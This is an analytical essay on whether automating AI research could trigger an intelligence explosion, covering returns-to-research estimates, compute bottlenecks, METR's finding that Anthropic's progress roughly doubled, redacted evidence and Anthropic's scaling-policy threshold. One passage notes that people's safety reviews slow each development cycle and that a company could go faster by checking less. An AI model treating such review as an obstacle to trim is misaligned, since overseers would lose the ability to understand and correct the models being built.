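The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented diminishing returns to research across many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. The growth a given number of researchers could achieve had fallen by about 7% a year.

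These figures imply a high returns parameter, r, even though they look like evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 at which fully automated research starts to accelerate. Chip progress didn't explode, because people did the research and better chips didn't add more researchers. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates, so whether harder problems cancel the gain from automating AI research depends on the rate for AI software.

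### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from 2024 that efficiency triples every year. It assumes that research effort also triples, because the staff of leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Equal growth rates give an r of 1, which is close to Forethought's estimate and exactly on the threshold.

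Other estimates of efficiency lead to very different answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows the values of r implied by this figure and by several that Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming that research effort triples every year.

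| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Scores on many benchmarks (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 6 times | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

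Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Automated researchers would also improve the later stages, so the broader estimates are more relevant. But they depend on guesses about how much computing power companies have used since 2024, which most companies keep secret.

Anthropic has since released some of this information. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, thought outsiders had generally overestimated the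 computing power behind Claude, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If outsiders overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than they calculated, and r is higher.

Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI coders accounts for even 5% of research spending and keeps growing at that rate, total research effort grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. A threefold gain in efficiency would then imply an r of only 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because it happened after 2024, the date of their efficiency estimate.

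The estimates therefore range from well below the threshold to well above it. They are too uncertain to show whether diminishing returns would stop an explosion.

### A burst or a lasting acceleration

Diminishing returns affect a one-time increase in research effort differently from a continuing increase. Suppose r is 1 and research effort has been tripling every year, so efficiency has too. The table shows the gain in efficiency in each of the next four years.

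| What happens to research effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps tripling every year | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| It jumps tenfold, then triples every year | 21 times | 3.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
| It jumps tenfold, then stays flat | 12 times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| It starts growing ninefold every year | 5 times | 8.2 times | 8.9 times | 9 times |

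A tenfold jump has a huge effect at first because a few months of the new effort exceed all the research done before. Within two years, though, most past research also dates from after the jump, and the yearly gain is nearly back to normal. The company keeps what it gained and stays about two years ahead of where it would have been. If its effort stops growing after the jump, progress becomes slower than it was originally. Only effort that grows faster every year keeps up a faster pace. (A ninefold gain is two triplings, so the last company ends up progressing twice as fast.)

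One generation of AI tools, however good, therefore produces a burst. For the faster pace to last, each new model has to make research more productive than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much it would have to add, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Their calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
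2. When r is 1, the next tripling takes three times as much research.
3. Those 7 points therefore have to triple research effort, or the next tripling will take longer than the last.
4. Spread over 7 points, this means a gain in research productivity of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if AI had made the company's research four times as productive over that period, as its staff reported for their own work, the gain would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the gain per point is increasing.

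The 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and r is 1.6, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. But staff were describing the uplift to their labour, and under the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, a fourfold labour uplift raises research output only about 2.1-fold. That is a gain of about 5% per point, which is below both thresholds.

An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Amdahl's law applies to training costs too, so even if AI made half of the process free, training would only become twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's possible speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running models faster, and less with new model designs, and they call the likely result "growth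 spurts".

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who worked on the paper, discussed such limits in a July 2026 note for METR. They listed shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI gets better only at particular kinds of research. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

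If a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips, how much faster its research goes depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. This elasticity is higher if careful thought or smaller tests can replace some experiments.

The table uses the standard formula for combining two inputs and assumes that labour and computing power matter equally at the start.

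| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (they barely substitute) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 (they substitute easily) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a limit, while above 1 there is no limit. At an elasticity of 0.5 the limit is 2, and the first tenfold increase in labour brings output most of the way there.

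The last three rows are almost the same when labour only doubles, so it is hard to predict the effect of full automation from modest gains. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made research at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If so, the labour uplift would have to be 2.9 at an elasticity of 1, or 5.7 at an elasticity of 0.5. Estimates of the uplift at Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5 to 12, so either elasticity is possible.

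The elasticity also changes how high r must be for an explosion. If labour and chips substitute easily, r still has to exceed only 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, more AI researchers raise research output less than proportionally, so r has to be higher. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, it has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Only the highest estimate in the earlier table is above that. Below an elasticity of 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration however large the automated workforce becomes, unless ideas get easier to find as research advances.

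### What company spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies spend their money. A company that wants as much research as possible for its budget will buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies use 2.6% more of it per employee in response, the elasticity is about 2.6. The paper uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

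They made the calculation in two ways, and the results pointed in opposite directions:

| What counts as the second input to research | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour can replace it easily, so a software-only explosion is possible |
| Experiments close to the size of the company's largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour can hardly replace them, so such an explosion is implausible |

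(A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The results differ depending on how large experiments need to be. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so it has become abundant if small experiments are good enough. But the largest models grew even faster, which made full-scale experiments more expensive. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to that size, computing power has become scarcer.

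The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing power for most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments a company can run constant, but the second calculation is supposed to measure how companies change that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

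The ratio also looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If so, experiments used nine times as much as training, not a third as much. Cunningham's colleagues include Whitfill and Wu, and the group calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

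### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a large speedup reply that companies waste much of the computing power they use for experiments and that better researchers would waste less. A hypothetical company has enough chips for ten experiments a week. Bugs ruin three of them, and one in ten of the rest leads to an improvement, so the company averages 0.7 improvements a week.

| Change | Working experiments a week | Share that succeed | Improvements a week |
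|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10% | 0.7 |
| AI catches every bug beforehand | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| AI also chooses better experiments | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| AI also makes each test half the size | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Together, these changes make research almost six times as productive without any extra chips. If experiments used nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing power, there was a lot of room to reduce that use.

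However, most of these savings have a limit. In this example, catching bugs can raise output by at most 43%, and choosing better experiments can raise their success rate to at most 100%. Such gains speed up progress only temporarily, like the tenfold jump in effort, unless AI keeps finding new savings.

Smaller tests have the most room for improvement. In Whitfill and Wu's example, researchers who can predict how a method will work at full scale from tests a thousandth of the size can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one full-scale test. In their model, this ability is fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, they could keep increasing the number of useful tests they run on the same chips, and the shortage of computing power would matter less.

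More efficient training helps in a similar way. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model as good as today's, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. But Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't let the company run more experiments at the scale of its largest training run. The company benefits only if findings from smaller runs carry over to that scale.

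Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a company can sometimes advance without making its final training runs much larger. Computing power for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which puts the highest estimate at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a ninth of that. A company with smaller final runs can do more experiments close to their size. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining. But a commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10²⁶, because the figure covers only "most" models. The figure also excludes experiments, so it doesn't show that the research behind these models used little computing power.

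### Findings that appear only at large scale

Small tests can mislead researchers when a method works well only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that tested it only on small models could easily discard it.

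Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In the table of efficiency estimates, pretraining gains were 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, they come to about 1.9-fold a year, also well below the estimates for large models. But Patel and Han couldn't include the companies' secret methods, which may explain part of the difference.

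Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute. In that model, automated researchers could make a large initial gain but would have to wait for more chips before making another.

Some improvements don't need a larger model. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Most of the gain must have come from later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This training also uses chips, but the company doesn't have to pretrain a bigger model each time.

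Methods that work better at larger scale can also make r look too high. A company usually discovers a method, then trains a larger model with it, and counts the whole gain as algorithmic progress. During a software-only explosion, the larger model wouldn't be available. In another of Davidson's invented examples, efficiency triples in a year by the usual calculation, but rises only 2.5-fold when the new algorithms are tested at the old scale. If research effort triples every year, this correction lowers r from 1 to about 0.8.

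Davidson thinks the actual correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, so training runs grow little between a discovery and its measurement. His argument is weaker for public estimates, which often compare models trained years apart. Even a small correction could matter if the true value of r is close to 1.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

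Companies keep buying more chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth now seems slower. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published both estimates, sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

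This growth would keep progress going even if labour can't replace experiments at all. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year and research effort can grow only as fast as that stock, effort still grows almost as quickly as the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume for the past, so efficiency would improve at nearly its old pace. A severe shortage of computing power for experiments would therefore prevent a lasting acceleration.

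If labour can replace some experiments, AI could easily make up for slower growth in chips. Under Greenblatt's weights, a company whose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold needs its research labour to grow only about 20% more each year to compensate.

The supply of AI labour may be growing faster than the supply of experiments. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If companies devoted a constant share of each to research, AI labour per experiment would grow about 1.8-fold each year at these rates. The elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiments would then matter more every year.

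Companies also have to divide their chips between research and customers. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. This makes research more expensive, because every chip used for experiments could be earning money instead. Customers' payments can also fund more chips, but adding chips takes longer than improving software. Local opposition to data centres slows this further. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 cancelled projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

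### Training time, data and human review

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. A large training run, for example, can take months, which slows the feedback loop but does not stop it.

Data could be a more serious limit. Patel and Han credit better data with an efficiency gain more than three times as large as that from better model designs. Some work on data, such as filtering text from the web, is easy to automate, but Cunningham and colleagues think filtering may give only a one-off gain. They expect the supply of data for later training to be more flexible, because AI could help design the tasks on which models practise. AI seems less able to speed up the collection of data from the outside world, such as the result of a laboratory experiment or of a business decision that takes a year to prove right. A shortage of such data might slow progress in medicine or management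 without slowing progress in coding, so AI could keep getting better at AI research while improving much less at other work.

Research slows when people have to approve what AI does. Suppose a company takes 13 weeks to develop a new model, including two weeks in which people check it for safety. If AI cuts the other 11 weeks to one, the whole cycle still takes three weeks. Development as a whole is then 4.3 times as fast, even though the work other than the safety checks is 11 times as fast.

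*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats such work as part of a wider problem. In its model, research tasks depend on each other, so as long as some still need people, each additional copy of an AI helps less. Review is partly different, because a company may want people to keep doing it even after AI can. The company could also speed up its research by checking less, but it would then know less about the models it is building.

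## Whether progress at AI companies has already sped up

Anthropic's progress has probably sped up despite these limits. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate covers one company over one year, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

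METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The data included scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

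Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

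### What the index measures

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed,

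expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 15, but both are equal steps in ability on the index.

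The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, an organisation that charts AI trends. Anthropic's version, adapted from Epoch AI's code, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

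A claim that progress has doubled therefore depends on whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. By the formula, improving from 97% to 98.5% counts as much as improving from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can matter a lot once models have nearly solved a benchmark. METR noted that this is increasingly the case for Anthropic's benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that the index overestimates a model's ability if a company has optimised the model for particular benchmarks.

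### How much faster

Before October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it couldn't publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

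The 95% interval lies well above 1, but it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about the scale and about which models belong in the trend. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly sped up at all, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

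METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may have trailed the best models in 2025, so part of their later improvement was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Those models' scores would then be inflated, making past progress look too fast and the recent speedup too small. Todd suggested in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic's index and the public one might also differ because they give different weights to agentic coding and mathematics.

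The answer also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Anthropic made a similar calculation in April, after developing Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's scores, Anthropic found a speedup of 1.86 when it started the new trend at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 with a different starting point.

With so few models, a single large improvement can look like a faster trend. If Anthropic had kept to its old pace of 15 points a year and gained another 14 points all at once, its scores would still have risen by 29 points in a year. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support this interpretation, with Mythos Preview as the jump, but he argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the faster trend. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation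 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR concluded more cautiously that these models make a lasting change more plausible.

All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work. If research taste is improving more slowly than benchmark scores, the index overstates how much Anthropic's models have improved as researchers.

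### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI may have become the main cause only during 2026.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still contributes mostly by helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

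Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he proposes computing power for experiments as another likely cause of the speedup. This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, because a company can keep its final training runs on their old growth path while buying many more chips for trial runs.

AI progress has also sped up in the past for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. AI was doing little AI research at the time. The speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

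METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the speedup at Anthropic is in addition to most of the earlier speedup. But the earlier speedup shows that a doubling isn't in itself evidence of automation, because a new training method can have the same effect. Showing that AI was the cause requires evidence about what happened inside the company, and Anthropic has withheld most of it.

### What Anthropic withheld

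Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which METR was allowed to describe in general terms. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He added that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

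The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Enough of the benchmark trend is public for others to argue about the scale and the choice of models. But Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause, so outsiders cannot examine the 80% figure. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

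### Discoveries that anyone can count

Public records avoid this problem. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which uses public data over time to examine whether language models have raised the rate at which people and AI systems make discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Part of this increase may be temporary. Selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws before Anthropic announced it in April, so the June figure may include a backlog. Old software also contains many undiscovered flaws, and a much better tool can uncover a lot of them at once.

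More discoveries don't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster. Even if models improve at a constant rate, the number of vulnerabilities they find can rise suddenly when one becomes good enough to search without help. In mathematics too, a slight improvement can let a model prove a theorem that an earlier one almost proved, and only complete proofs are counted.

Discoveries in algorithms are more direct evidence, because a better training algorithm gets more out of the same compute. In April METR studied one public record of such improvements, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and separated the contributions of people from those of AI agents. But the leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, so a speedup inside them might not show up in public records.

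### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed itself to a definition of when AI is speeding up its research dramatically. It appears in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in the version that took effect in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
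2. The automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the pace had doubled yet. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, says the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

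METR read a private version that was less definite than the public one. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested far more precision than the data allowed.

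In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

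Just before METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's figures don't settle this, because the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2 and the interval around it extends well to either side. The comparison periods may also differ. METR measured the speedup against an average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate the company sustained. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, its fastest sustained rate was higher than METR's average, and the speedup by the policy's definition is smaller. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic only expects, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

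### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She estimates the labour uplift in three steps:

1. Progress has doubled, and growth in training compute did not cause it. Compute multipliers must therefore be arriving 2 to 3 times as fast.
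2. Researchers need computing power as well as labour to find compute multipliers. If the two matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of the first number, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, the uplift has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

The first step assumes that points on the index correspond to growth in effective compute, and that training compute contributes a certain share of that growth. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so effective compute grew 16-fold. At twice the pace, effective compute grows 256-fold in a year. Training compute still grows fourfold, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 64-fold, which is three years of growth at the old rate. If algorithmic efficiency had contributed twice as much as training compute, it would need to improve only 2.5 times as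 fast as before.

Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1.7. If that is right and the two inputs start out equal, compute multipliers arrive 2.4 times as fast, and the second step gives a labour uplift of about 6.

The second step assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power for experiments is exactly 1. The table varies only this elasticity and keeps the two inputs equally important.

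| Elasticity of substitution | Labour uplift needed for multipliers 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour can double the rate at which compute multipliers arrive. If AI caused most of the speedup, METR's estimate is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of computing power for experiments. Otherwise, the labour uplift could be much lower than Cotra thinks, and there could still be a severe shortage.

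Tadepalli's explanation falls between these cases. Suppose compute multipliers arrive 2.5 times as fast, but Anthropic also has twice as much computing power for experiments as it would have had on its old trend. Under Cotra's assumption, the labour uplift is then about 3 instead of 6.3.

Other forecasters have reached similar numbers. Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that doubling AI progress would take a labour uplift of about 5, while the AI Futures Project's model implied about 8. Kwa calculated that doubling the pace of research, which corresponds to the second column of the table, would take an uplift of 3.5, close to Cotra's 4.

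The third step assumes that the human workforce and the stock of chips keep growing at their old rates, so AI has to supply all the extra effort. The longer the faster pace lasts, the more effort AI has to supply. If research effort used to triple every year and compute multipliers begin to arrive twice as fast, the labour uplift has to be 4 at the start, 7 after three months, 12 after six months and 36 after a year.

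A figure near 10 is therefore plausible if AI has been the main cause of the faster progress for only a few months, which is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. That figure would be too low if AI had been the main cause for the whole year of faster progress. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

Cotra notes that her calculation lines up with the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic employees report. That number comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Self-reports have been far off in both directions, so the agreement adds little support to Cotra's calculation.

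### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra expects the speedup to compound. By what she calls a naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence within a year.

A made-up growth rule shows how this could happen so quickly. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace. Suppose the pace doubles again after every two years' worth. The next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that would take three months, and the two after that would take six weeks. Anthropic would make ten more years' worth of progress before October 2027.

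The calculation depends on the pace continuing to double, and one year of data can't show that it will. The same 29-point rise in Anthropic's scores fits three different accounts, which imply very different gains in 2027:

| What has happened since October 2025 | Expected gain in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Scores jumped once, and the underlying pace hasn't changed | About 15 points |
| The pace doubled and will stay there | About 29 points |
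| The pace doubled and will keep rising | 60 to 75 points |

The last row converts a result from the AI Futures Project's model, which Globaia reports as four to five years' worth of progress in 2027. The newest unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, but nobody can yet tell whether the pace has doubled and settled or is still rising. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who write the newsletter *Scheme*, think that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 instead of 2027 if one larger training run caused the jump and the real speedup is only 1.2 to 1.5. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which makes this cause less likely, but it still considers a real speedup of that size possible.

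Diminishing returns could also stop the pace from rising. In the example where compute multipliers arrive twice as fast, the labour uplift has to grow ninefold every year just to keep the pace constant.

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of one significant. This is the strongest public support for Cotra's expectation, because METR saw internal forecasts that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, METR thinks it may have missed some, and Anthropic redacted the details.

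Even if AI research keeps accelerating, superintelligence may take longer. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI may soon become superhuman at AI research, but think it will then need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but doesn't yet have a firm view.
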